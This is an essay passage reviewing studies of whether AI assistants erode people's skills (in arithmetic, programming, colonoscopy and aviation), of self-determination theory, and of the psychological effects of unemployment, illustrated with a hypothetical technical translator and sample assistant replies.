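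In the second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers decided whom to exclude using three easy problems set before anyone had an assistant. This time they dropped about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the easy problems and removed it when the AI group lost its assistant, so that both groups lost something. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first experiment had probably overstated the harm, but the second still found some.

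The third experiment showed that the effect isn't limited to arithmetic. It used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants who had used the assistant answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

In the second experiment, the low scores came mainly from people who had asked the assistant for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems. But asking for answers may not have caused the low scores. People who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, although both groups had practised without AI. Those who didn't use the assistant were probably better at fractions to begin with, and those who asked for answers may have been worse. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems, but people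 who do equally well on easy problems can still differ on hard ones.

The experiment took about 15 minutes, and participants did the final problems immediately after losing access to the assistant. Nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted until the next day. The control group had also just practiced more, so the gap may reflect practice the AI group missed rather than ability it lost.

### Developers and an unfamiliar library

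In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a situation closer to learning on the job. They asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. More than half had been programming for at least seven years. Half of the developers could use an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution to both tasks. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

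Developers with the assistant scored about 50% on the quiz, and those without it scored about 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without the assistant had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails. The developers with the assistant weren't significantly faster, because some of them spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions to it.

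Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
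| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the two people who scored 86% are too little evidence to base a training course on. Even so, the seven who asked only about concepts learned about as much as developers without AI and finished only a few minutes after the fastest group. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code did worst, but they were also the slowest, so they may simply have found the tasks hardest.

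Shen and Tamkin expect people to lose more knowledge with coding agents than with assistants they have to question, since writing a question about a task requires some thought about it. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings, so they moved to another recruitment platform where they could record screens. Liu and colleagues only asked their participants not to use outside help, so some may have cheated, which could have pushed the results in either direction.

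### Changing how people use the assistant

Trials in which researchers decide what kind of help each person gets provide better evidence on the way people use an assistant. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one with high-school mathematics students. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades in practice but 17% lower grades in an exam without AI. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, and its users did no worse in the exam than students who had practised without AI. The students with the ordinary version didn't realise that their exam performance had suffered.

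The trial supports scaffolding for someone who is learning, such as the translator when she takes up programming. But some learners resent an assistant that withholds answers, or switch to one that doesn't. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people use an assistant without restricting it. In August 2026 they had 704 people in the UK practise fractions and then take a test without AI. Their assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if the user explicitly asked for it.

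People who practised with this assistant got 62% on the test, compared with 65% for people who practised without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error was wide enough that the assistant could still have caused a substantial loss. But fewer than 40% of its users ever asked for a full answer, whereas most of the AI users in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues had mainly wanted answers. Maier and colleagues think simply having to ask may have put people off. They had also told participants in advance that the test would be unaided, which gave them a reason to practise.

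After each problem, some participants saw a short AI-written note. It described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding, but didn't tell them to ask for less help. The notes roughly halved the odds that someone would request a full answer, and people who got them did better on the test. Participants with the notes alone averaged 67%, against 62% for those who had the assistant and no notes. The improvement only just passed the statistical test the researchers had chosen in advance, so somebody should repeat the trial before developers rely on the result.

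Maier and colleagues also tried a points system. A correct answer earned ten points if the user had asked for no more than guidance, and one point if they had asked for the full answer. This didn't significantly reduce requests for answers or improve the test scores. It mainly made people use the assistant less for everything, including help that might have taught them something.

An assistant could do something similar for the translator by telling her that it had drafted 40 of the 42 pages she delivered that month and letting her decide whether she minds. But unlike the people in the trial, who knew they would be tested within minutes, she may never be tested.

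### Colonoscopy in Poland, Norway and Japan

The best-known study of experienced workers comes from four medical centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but they still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared those examinations with ones from the three months before the tool arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

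If the tool caused this, experienced people can lose a noticeable part of a skill in about three months while still using it at work. This may happen because doctors look around the screen less when they expect software to point things out. An earlier study found that their eyes travelled a shorter distance when the tool was on.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several reasons for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues don't make clear whether chance alone decided which of the later patients had an examination without AI, and they don't report how long doctors spent looking. They also had too few examinations to follow individual doctors. The patients differed too. For example, 62% of the earlier group were women, compared with 55% of the later one. This difference can't explain the fall, because doctors find adenomas more often in men, but it suggests the groups may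 have differed in ways nobody recorded.

Critics cited by Margondai and colleagues add that two other measures didn't fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But neither result is strong evidence against one. The average number of adenomas found per examination dropped by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is similar to the main result and narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter more for patients, didn't change, but doctors found so few that the study could have missed a modest decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning that it comes from a single study or a weak design and is a reason for further research.

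In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they had the tool, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no real change between the first period and the last. The six more experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three periods.

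The AI tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group clearly gained or lost skill from it. Six doctors did worse after the AI period than before it, five did better and two stayed about the same. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, so their individual results are unreliable.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. It compared 4,712 examinations over three years, matching patients from rooms with the tool to similar patients from rooms without it. The 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026, gives the number) didn't get worse at working unaided. Those who had been good at finding adenomas before the hospital bought the tool improved even in the rooms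 without AI, while the weaker ones stayed about the same. But the study took place in a single centre, and the research team included developers of the AI system, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | 13, of whom 7 were less experienced | 53, with no novices |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443 | 5,013 | 4,712 |
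| When they worked without AI | While using it for other patients | After they had stopped using it | While using it for other patients |
| Detection without AI | Fell | No clear change | Held steady or improved |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing could explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the loss may be temporary. That is plausible, but it doesn't fit the Japanese doctors, who also moved between examinations with and without AI and did not get worse at detection without it.

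The length of the studies may matter more. Doctors tend to improve over three years with or without AI, and Okumura and colleagues had no group of doctors who never used it. Ordinary learning could therefore have hidden a loss of skill from using it. The Polish comparison covered only a few months, which left little time for learning but made the result more likely to reflect a chance difference between the two groups of patients.

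The Norwegian study is the only direct evidence about what happens after people stop using the AI. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the margin of error runs from a 24% drop in the odds to a 12% rise, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. This comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things. A less reassuring possible explanation for the Norwegian result is that the experienced doctors mostly ignored the tool, in which case they would have been unlikely to lose skill to it. The tool didn't help them find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some of them disliked it.

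In all three countries, the doctor still handled the camera and watched the screen throughout, while the AI only pointed things out. A translator who corrects a machine draft also still reads the text. But when she pastes in a chapter and sends off the result without correcting it, she gives up much more of the work than any of these doctors did.

### Programmers, lawyers and call-centre staff

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise programming problems and compete for ratings, from 2018 to 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it in how people practised, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT was released, users with stronger signs of AI use tended to improve their ratings less. For each standard deviation increase in these signs, the gain was about 18 points smaller,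 or 6% of the average gain.

This didn't clearly hold for users who had also reached the finals of two elite competitions that ban AI. In one of these competitions, among finalists who had started competing after AI coding tools arrived, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern were on teams that scored somewhat higher. Yao's explanation is that some people use AI to replace practice while others use it to practise better, and that the qualifying rounds eliminate the first group.

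Other explanations might also fit the data. A programmer who is improving will also solve more problems at the first attempt. The timing of the change in how people practised doesn't closely match the release dates of the AI tools. And the ratings measure programmers against each other, so a smaller gain means that someone fell behind the others, which can happen without any loss of skill.

Yao also describes two studies of people at work, with more encouraging results. In a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026), practising patent lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. When all the lawyers later did a task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't. The junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them did either well or badly, perhaps because some had learned from AI while others had let it do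 the work they would have learned from.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied call-centre staff whose AI assistant suggested replies to customers. When the assistant broke down, staff who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They had apparently learned something from its suggestions, though some of them would have become faster with time anyway.

Wiles and colleagues, whose study Shen and Tamkin cite, gave AI to other consultants, who had no technical training, so that they could do data science. They compared the AI to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants' new abilities disappeared when it was taken away. The AI hadn't eroded their data science skills, since they had none to begin with. The translator would be in the same position if the assistant wrote a script for her, and she might not mind.

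The patent lawyers are probably the closest match to the translator, because they draft exacting technical documents for a living. Seniority seems to have helped them, which is encouraging for someone with twenty years' experience but less so for the agency's new recruit. But the lawyers kept drafting throughout the experiment, and the translator gets less practice than that if the agency sends her only a few drafts a month. A study of surgical robots gives another reason to worry about recruits. When an expert surgeon could do the whole operation from a console, trainees had less to do, the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees had to find their own.

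### Pilots and unused skills

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and they still have to take over when it fails. Margondai and colleagues summarise a study by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skills. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more.

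If translation is similar, the translator might still write a clean sentence as quickly as ever after three years of correcting drafts, but be slower to notice that two pages of the original contradict each other or to work out what an ambiguous instruction must mean. This is a guess, since none of these studies included translators.

Psychologists were studying how unused skills fade long before generative AI. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) combined the results of many such studies. It found that performance tends to fall further the longer people go without practice, and that it falls more on mental tasks and tasks requiring accuracy than on physical ones. Technical translation is mental work that requires accuracy, so this evidence suggests it should fade faster than a physical skill such as riding a bicycle.

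Much of this research tested people on things they had learned recently, though, and twenty years of daily work probably protects a skill better than a training course. People also tend to relearn things faster than they first learned them, as Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in 1885 by memorising lists of syllables and relearning them later. A translator whose skills had faded would still be far ahead of a beginner.

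### People who have stopped doing the work

None of these studies of AI followed people who had stopped doing the work entirely. The Polish and Japanese doctors still did some colonoscopies unaided. The Norwegian doctors kept examining patients after they gave up the tool, so practice could have restored any lost skill while Pedersen and colleagues were measuring it. Their results are therefore somewhat reassuring for a translator who still occasionally drafts a chapter by hand, but they are much weaker evidence about one who now only pastes chapters into an assistant or has left the trade.

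The studies also provide little evidence of how long a loss lasts. Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Maier and colleagues all tested people straight after a single session. Budzyń and colleagues found a decline over a few months but didn't test whether it went away. Pedersen and colleagues looked for a lasting change but found no clear loss, so they couldn't measure recovery. An assistant therefore has no basis for telling the translator that she would lose her French within a year or that she could pick it up again in a month.

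An assistant can be more confident about what to do when the user is learning something new. Both Bastani and colleagues and Maier and colleagues found that learners did better when they later worked without AI if the assistant had steered them away from complete answers or shown them how often they asked for them. Whether the same methods preserve an existing skill is a separate question, as is whether correcting drafts is enough to maintain one.

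A researcher could find out how fast an unused skill fades by paying translators who stopped translating by hand a year ago, and others who stopped five years ago, to translate a few pages without AI. Most of them would have old work to compare the results with, unlike the participants in the fraction experiments. The translator, who has twenty years of old work, could translate a page of an unfamiliar manual by hand and ask a colleague to compare it with a page she translated before the agency changed its methods.

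## Whether people need to feel competent

If the translator compares a new page with an old one, she may find that she has got worse. Getting worse would cost her money only if someone still paid for the skill. But according to *self-determination theory*, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, people need to feel competent, autonomous and connected to others to do well. If that is right, losing a skill could harm someone even if she has no practical use for it.

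Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, compare a psychological need to a plant's need for water. People may badly want power or wealth, but many are healthy without either, so Deci and Ryan don't count these as needs. The three needs they do count are competence, the sense of having an effect on the world and getting better at things; relatedness, caring for other people and being cared for; and autonomy, acting willingly and in line with one's own values. They claim that all three are innate and that everyone needs each of them, so someone who feels very competent can still suffer from being lonely.

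Deci and Ryan write that autonomy doesn't require "being separate from, not relying upon, or being independent of others", though people often equate it with independence. A translator who gladly hands her chapters to an assistant can therefore be fully autonomous. She is less autonomous if she hands them over because the agency's deadlines leave her no time to translate them herself.

### Why she might practise

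Deci and Ryan also distinguish between reasons for doing something. People are *intrinsically motivated* when they do it because it interests them and would do it without any reward. Other reasons vary in how much they are a person's own. Suppose the translator drafts a page by hand every morning. If she does it only because the agency insists, her motivation is external. If she does it because she would be ashamed to let her French get worse, she is pressuring herself, which Deci and Ryan call *introjection*. They class both as *controlled* motivation. If she practises because she thinks someone should be able to check safety instructions properly, her motivation is *autonomous*, even if she finds the practice dull.

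Researchers usually measure how autonomous people's motivation is by having them rate a list of reasons for doing something. In many such studies, people with more autonomous reasons persisted longer and felt better. Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires, but in one study of smokers, trained observers rated how far doctors supported their patients' autonomy, and researchers used biochemical tests to check who had stopped smoking. Patients of more supportive doctors had more autonomous reasons to quit, and patients with more autonomous reasons were more likely to have quit 6 and 30 months later.

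Experiments have also found that deadlines, surveillance and threats weaken intrinsic motivation, while choice strengthens it. Praise strengthens it too, but only if people feel responsible for having done well. So if a customer praises a manual that the assistant drafted, the translator may get little sense of competence from the praise.

### Need satisfaction at work

Much of the evidence on adults comes from studies of people at work. *A Review of Self-Determination Theory's Basic Psychological Needs at Work* (Van den Broeck, Ferris and colleagues, 2016) combined 99 studies, which covered 119 separate samples. Employees in such studies rate statements such as "I feel competent at my job" and "At work, I feel part of a group". The table shows how strongly their answers correlated with three outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

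| Need satisfied at work | General well-being | Burnout | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.58 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Autonomy | 0.52 | −0.60 | 0.29 |
| Relatedness | 0.44 | −0.39 | 0.26 |

These figures include a correction for imprecise questionnaires. Without the correction, the correlation between competence and well-being is 0.49. Together, the three needs account for about 40% of the differences between employees in general well-being, but only 15% in life satisfaction and 17% in task performance.

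These are large correlations for psychology, but they don't show that feeling competent makes people happy. In most of the studies, people rated their needs and their well-being at the same time. A cheerful person may rate both highly, and someone who is depressed may feel incompetent because of the depression. Some questionnaires also include the effect in their measure of the cause. One widely used scale counts agreement with "I enjoy the challenge my work provides" as a sign that a need is satisfied, when enjoyment is supposed to be one of the results of satisfying it.

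Diary studies address part of this problem by comparing the same person on different days. Deci and Ryan report that people had better days when they felt more competent and autonomous than usual, which a cheerful personality can't explain. A good mood in the evening could still affect everything a person writes about that day.

*Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs* (Slemp, Field and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people do better when others support their needs. It used a much larger data set, with 881 samples and 443,556 people, and the results broadly fit the theory. But some effects were weaker when researchers left more time between measurements. The benefits of support may fade, or studies that measured everything at once may have exaggerated them.

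The theory did worst at predicting controlled motivation. Deci and Ryan expect people whose needs are met to rely less on outside pressure, but the three needs explained only 1% of the variation in how much employees worked for rewards or out of guilt. Van den Broeck and colleagues admit that, on a strict reading, this could disqualify all three as basic needs. They think researchers should measure frustrated needs separately, since a person can lack satisfaction without feeling thwarted. They also found few studies that tested the three needs against other possible needs, such as status. The translator has lost some status along with her work, and she can't tell from these studies which loss matters more.

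Every sample in their review also consisted of people in organisations. The correlation of 0.58 therefore comes from comparing employees who feel competent at their jobs with employees who don't, and it can't predict how someone will feel after losing an occupation.

### Whether the needs are universal

Deci and Ryan say that the needs hold in every culture, though people may meet them in different ways. By 2000 they could cite similar results among workers in Bulgarian state-owned companies and students in Russia, Germany and Japan. In 2016, Van den Broeck and colleagues tried to test the claim in the workplace but found too few studies from outside individualistic countries.

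An experiment by Iyengar and Lepper (1999) shows why the claim is hard to test. American participants were most motivated when they made their own choices. Asian participants were most motivated when trusted members of their own group chose for them. Deci and Ryan conclude that both groups were autonomous, because people can willingly adopt a choice made by someone they identify with. That may be true, but if choosing for oneself and accepting another's choice can both count as autonomy, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the theory.

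Both groups were least motivated when a stranger or someone they didn't trust had imposed the choice. For most users, an assistant that assigns exercises is probably closer to a stranger than to a trusted relative.

### Going back to work without the assistant

Using AI for one task may make the next one more boring to do without it. Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with about 3,500 people, as reported in Fortune (2025). Participants did ordinary office writing, such as drafting an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for their first task but not their second, while others worked alone throughout. When the ChatGPT users went back to working alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%.

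On a seven-point scale, an 11% fall would take someone from 5 to about 4.5. That is noticeable but modest, and it followed a single task. The experiments don't show whether the boredom would fade after a week of working alone or grow after a year with an assistant. Few people love writing performance reviews, so a translator who enjoys her craft might react differently. But if she found the first page she had translated by hand in months tedious, she could easily conclude that she no longer likes translating, when the contrast with using the assistant may be part of the reason. That explanation fits with the finding by Liu and colleagues that people gave up more easily after losing an assistant. An assistant could usefully tell her about the contrast before she decides to give up translating.

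*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports two studies of creative work, most of it unpaid. In the first, 201 Americans recalled something they had made alone and something they had made with AI, and rated their reasons for making each. Intrinsic motivation averaged 4.93 out of 7 for the work made alone and 4.08 for the work made with AI. In the second, with 250 people in the UK, the averages were 4.81 and 4.21. Participants also felt more like themselves when they had worked alone.

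People choose which projects to use AI for, though, and they probably keep the ones they care about most for themselves. The gap may therefore partly reflect differences between the projects rather than the use of AI. Carson and colleagues also cite research in which using AI reduced experts' sense of ownership and control more than novices', so the translator might mind AI's help more with a poem than with a computer program.

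### What AI users say about the three needs

Students often say that AI makes them feel more capable. In *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026), students who used chatbots reported the most improvement in competence, mainly because they felt less frustrated. They reported less improvement in autonomy and the least in relatedness. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in studies that compared teaching with and without AI, but notes that evidence is still scarce. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews in which generative AI raised students' motivation, whereas Wu and colleagues found lower motivation among people who had just stopped using it.

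Other students describe a loss. Software students interviewed for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) said that work they had largely left to AI felt empty. One called AI a "massive crutch" and said the group couldn't have progressed without it. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), a beginner who asked AI only for help with errors said that even this took away some of the sense of accomplishment. Students who had AI write their code described a more lasting loss.

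These accounts are compatible if what matters is how much of the work people feel they did. A student can take credit for solving a problem they finally understood after an explanation, but not for pasting in a solution. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which everyone had an AI writing assistant, but some people's assistants used passages they had highlighted while reading. Those people accepted more of the assistant's text and felt less autonomous. They also rated their ownership of the result lower, at 3.7 on average against 4.8 for the others, although both groups were about equally satisfied. An assistant that learns to write like the translator could have the same effect on her.

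However, making users do more doesn't always make them feel more competent. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) compared an assistant that co-wrote thank-you messages with people to one that used scaffolding. People with scaffolding felt that more of the text was theirs on one of two measures, but they were no more confident in their writing and rated the experience worse.

A feeling of competence can also be false. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) warns that people who get emotional support from AI may feel better able to cope than they are. The mathematics students in the trial by Bastani and colleagues did worse in the exam without realising it. An assistant could make the translator feel competent by praising her corrections regardless of quality. She would then score well on a questionnaire about her needs until a customer found the mistakes.

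### Feeling competent at something else

Deci and Ryan say that people can meet their needs through many different activities, so their theory doesn't require the translator to feel competent at translation. She could feel competent by getting better at singing, or by learning to look after her father well when he comes home from hospital. Caring for him might also meet her need for relatedness, which drafting manuals alone at a desk did little to meet.

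The translator might also feel competent at directing an assistant. Students in *Designing Knowledge Tools* (2025) described a strong sense of autonomy when they built and improved their own versions of ChatGPT instead of just using one. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found work with AI more meaningful when they took part in decisions and remained accountable for the results. If the translator chooses the terminology for a manual, instructs the assistant and takes responsibility for the finished text, she may feel that the translation is her own work.

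But a more capable assistant may leave her less to direct. In an experiment in *The New Social Image* (2026), people felt more motivated to work when a workplace AI was less competent or took less initiative, and they expected to use more of their skills and make more of their own decisions. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* concludes that giving people a passive role early in a creative task can lower their satisfaction and the quality of the work, and that good writers may suffer most. Rather than make an assistant worse at translation, a developer can have it wait to be asked.

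Researchers know less about how well one activity replaces another. The studies of employees measured competence at work and didn't test whether singing in a good choir made up for a bad job. The translator would probably need years to become as good at anything else as she was at translating manuals, and she may feel clumsy for much of that time. Deci and Ryan add that people whose needs go unmet sometimes settle for substitutes, and that these substitutes harm even people who say they value them. As with Elster's adaptive preferences, she could say she is content without having found competence elsewhere.

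The theory doesn't support an assistant that insists on teaching, either. If the assistant refuses to translate a chapter until a user has tried a page herself, she may gain a little competence, but the assistant has overridden her choice. Dependence can also threaten her autonomy, since someone who can't work without an assistant has to accept whatever terms come with it. Deci and Ryan wouldn't object if she were glad to rely on the assistant or had asked it for a lesson.

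### Answering "Should I keep my skill up?"

Psychologists call a way of talking *autonomy-supportive* if it helps people act for their own reasons. In 1994, Deci, Eghrari and colleagues tested three parts of it by giving people a boring task and varying whether they explained why the task was worth doing, acknowledged that it was dull, and stressed that people had a choice. Participants were then free to continue or do something else. Each of the three led people to choose to do more of the task, and to value and enjoy it more.

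Among people with at least two of the three, those who did more of the task tended to enjoy it more and feel freer, but among people with one or none, those who did more tended to enjoy it less and feel less free, as if they were continuing out of guilt. A count of the pages the translator drafted by hand wouldn't, on its own, show an assistant whether the translator was enjoying the work or continuing out of guilt.

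When she asks "Should I keep my skill up?", a bad reply might be: "Yes. You spent twenty years building this skill and you'll regret it if you let it go. Translate one page by hand every day, starting with the one below, and I'll check tomorrow that you've done it." This uses guilt and surveillance to get her to practise. It gives her no reason she could weigh, and it predicts regret more confidently than the evidence on skill loss supports.

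Answering "That's entirely up to you!" would also be bad, because it leaves her free to choose but doesn't give her the help she wanted when she asked.

A better reply might be: "You said the corrections are getting tedious, so I can see why you might not want to write more manuals in your spare time. The best practical reason to keep drafting is that it may help you catch mistakes, such as a valve listed as closed that should be open. I don't know how quickly the skill would fade, or whether correcting drafts is enough to keep it. I doubt practice alone would bring back much paid work. You could draft a page now and then and compare it with your old work, or let the skill go and use the time for something you like better. Would you want to keep it if nobody paid you for it?"

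In this reply, the assistant acknowledges only the boredom she mentioned. Without that, it would have had to guess, and a translator who loves manuals might resent being told that they are tedious. The assistant also gives her a reason to stop and a reason to continue, and presents giving up the skill as a choice a sensible person might make. Depending on her family or culture, she might prefer to decide with her husband or an old colleague, and the assistant could suggest that if she has mentioned them.

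In the 1994 study, a person said the words, and the researchers chose the task. The same words may have less effect coming from an assistant, because users don't think it cares about them the way a good teacher does. Doctors use this style to help people stop smoking, which nearly everyone agrees is good for them, but a developer could misuse it to make users comfortable depending on its product. Adding "it's your choice" to a one-sided answer wouldn't make it fair, any more than "but you know best" did in the replies that misled the grader in the study by Sharma and colleagues.

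She has a real choice only if the assistant accepts either answer. If she says she would miss translating, the assistant could help her pick something to translate without AI and warn her that the first few pages may feel slow. If she says she is happy to let the skill go, it should translate the next chapter without bringing up practice again.

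## What job loss and retirement do to people

The translator may be content to lose her skill but still miss the pay, the few people she talked to and a job title she could mention at parties. These losses usually come together, so it is hard to know which hurts most.

### What a job gives besides pay

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job gives people five things besides a wage. It structures their time, brings them into contact with people outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a recognised place in society and keeps them active. She called the wage the manifest benefit of work and the other five the latent benefits, because employers provide them without meaning to.

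Jahoda's account grew out of a study of Marienthal, an Austrian town that depended on one factory. Most residents lost their jobs when it closed in the Great Depression. Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel went there in the early 1930s and found that people did less, even though they had much more free time. They borrowed fewer library books, and the men walked slowly and kept stopping in the street. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes one woman who wanted her job back for more than the money: "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

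But Marienthal had also become very poor. Hungry people may walk slowly too, so the study couldn't show how much of the apathy came from having no work and how much from having no money.

Jahoda's list also fits some jobs better than others. The translator has always worked alone at home, so she has lost less company than a laid-off office worker would. She has probably lost more of her place in society, since she introduced herself as a "technical translator" for twenty years. The Institute for Work & Health's *Unemployment and mental health* adds that people without a job can come to feel they no longer control their lives, which Jahoda left out.

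### How much harm unemployment does

*Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed people over time. The average unemployed person was more distressed than about 70% of people with jobs, a difference of 0.51 standard deviations. About 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of employed people.

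Distressed people may be more likely to lose their jobs and slower to find new ones, so unemployed people could be more distressed than employed people even if unemployment did no harm. Factory closures help separate the two explanations, because everyone loses their job whatever their state of mind. Paul and Moser concluded that unemployment causes distress, based on studies of such closures and studies that followed people over time. People's mental health also affected who lost a job and who found one, but only weakly.

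Findings on closures are mixed. Salm (2009) found no effect on the mental or physical health of older Americans whose employers had gone out of business. Marcus (2013) found that plant closures in Germany harmed workers' mental health, and their partners' almost as much. An assistant that hears only from a translator who lost her job could easily forget that her husband may be struggling too.

A newer review, *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, combined 38 studies that followed people over time and found a smaller difference of 0.19 standard deviations. Symptoms eased by a similar amount or slightly more when people found work again. The review rates this evidence as low-certainty. Still, 0.19 may be closer than 0.51 to the harm unemployment itself causes, because some of the larger gap probably existed before anyone lost a job.

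How far money protects people is less clear. Paul and Moser found that unemployment did more harm in countries with weak protection for the unemployed. *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), which combined 104 studies, found that the amount of unemployment benefit made no difference to the effect on mental health. Among unemployed people, though, mental health varied with their financial resources, support from others, how well they structured their time and how central work was to their lives. The translator is therefore likely to find losing work harder if translation was a large part of who she was than if it was mainly a way to pay the mortgage.

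Paul and Moser also report that programmes for unemployed people reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations among those who stayed out of work, so help can be worth having even when it doesn't lead to a job.

### Paid work or cash in a refugee camp

Hussam and colleagues tested whether work matters apart from the pay by giving some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh a job and others the same money without one. The law barred the 745 participants from formal employment, and many spent hours each day doing nothing. One group worked about three days a week for eight weeks. They walked around their part of the camp four times a day and ticked boxes on a picture sheet to record what their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day. A second group got the same pay, about $5.30 a week, just for answering a short weekly survey. A control group answered the survey for 60 cents.

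Hussam and colleagues combined seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth, into one index of well-being. Work raised the index by 0.21 units relative to the control group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could have been chance. Depression was ten percentage points less common among the workers than in the control group. Cash raised people's life satisfaction but did little for their mood or sense of control.

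After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work and asked what wage they would accept. About two-thirds were willing to work for nothing. More than half turned down about $2.50, roughly the average participant's savings, for answering a short survey so that they could keep working unpaid. Almost everyone who had said they wanted the extra week then did the work. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because people had to give up money to keep working.

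The researchers also tried to find out why the work helped, though they warn that most of these comparisons weren't randomised. Workers came to feel more valuable to their families. Cash without work seemed to make men feel less valuable, while women felt more valuable with either work or cash. Several of Jahoda's other benefits seemed to matter less. Workers had more conversations, but mostly on days when they weren't working, and people who had been idle for longest gained no more than the others. Giving some workers a calendar of their workdays in advance made no difference to their well-being, but this is only a weak test of time structure, because the workers without a calendar also had set days to work.

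The translator's life is very different. She isn't a refugee, nobody forbids her to work, and she has more to do at home than people in a camp had. The job in the experiment was also short, part-time and undemanding, and Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the result to other kinds of work. But the experiment does show that even a rather dull task can do people good beyond its pay. An assistant could therefore be wrong to assume that a translator who found pump manuals boring has lost only the income.

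### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

From 2020 until March 2024, the Austrian employment service guaranteed a job to every resident of the municipality around Marienthal who had been out of work for nine months or more. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the scheme by sorting the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly choosing one of each pair to start four months before the other.

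After about eight weeks of training, some participants took jobs with private employers and more joined a new social enterprise, which did gardening, carpentry and childcare. They could propose their own projects, such as refurbishing the local museum. Full-time jobs paid the minimum wage for the occupation, around €1,500 a month. Participants could refuse a job, but everyone who was offered one accepted.

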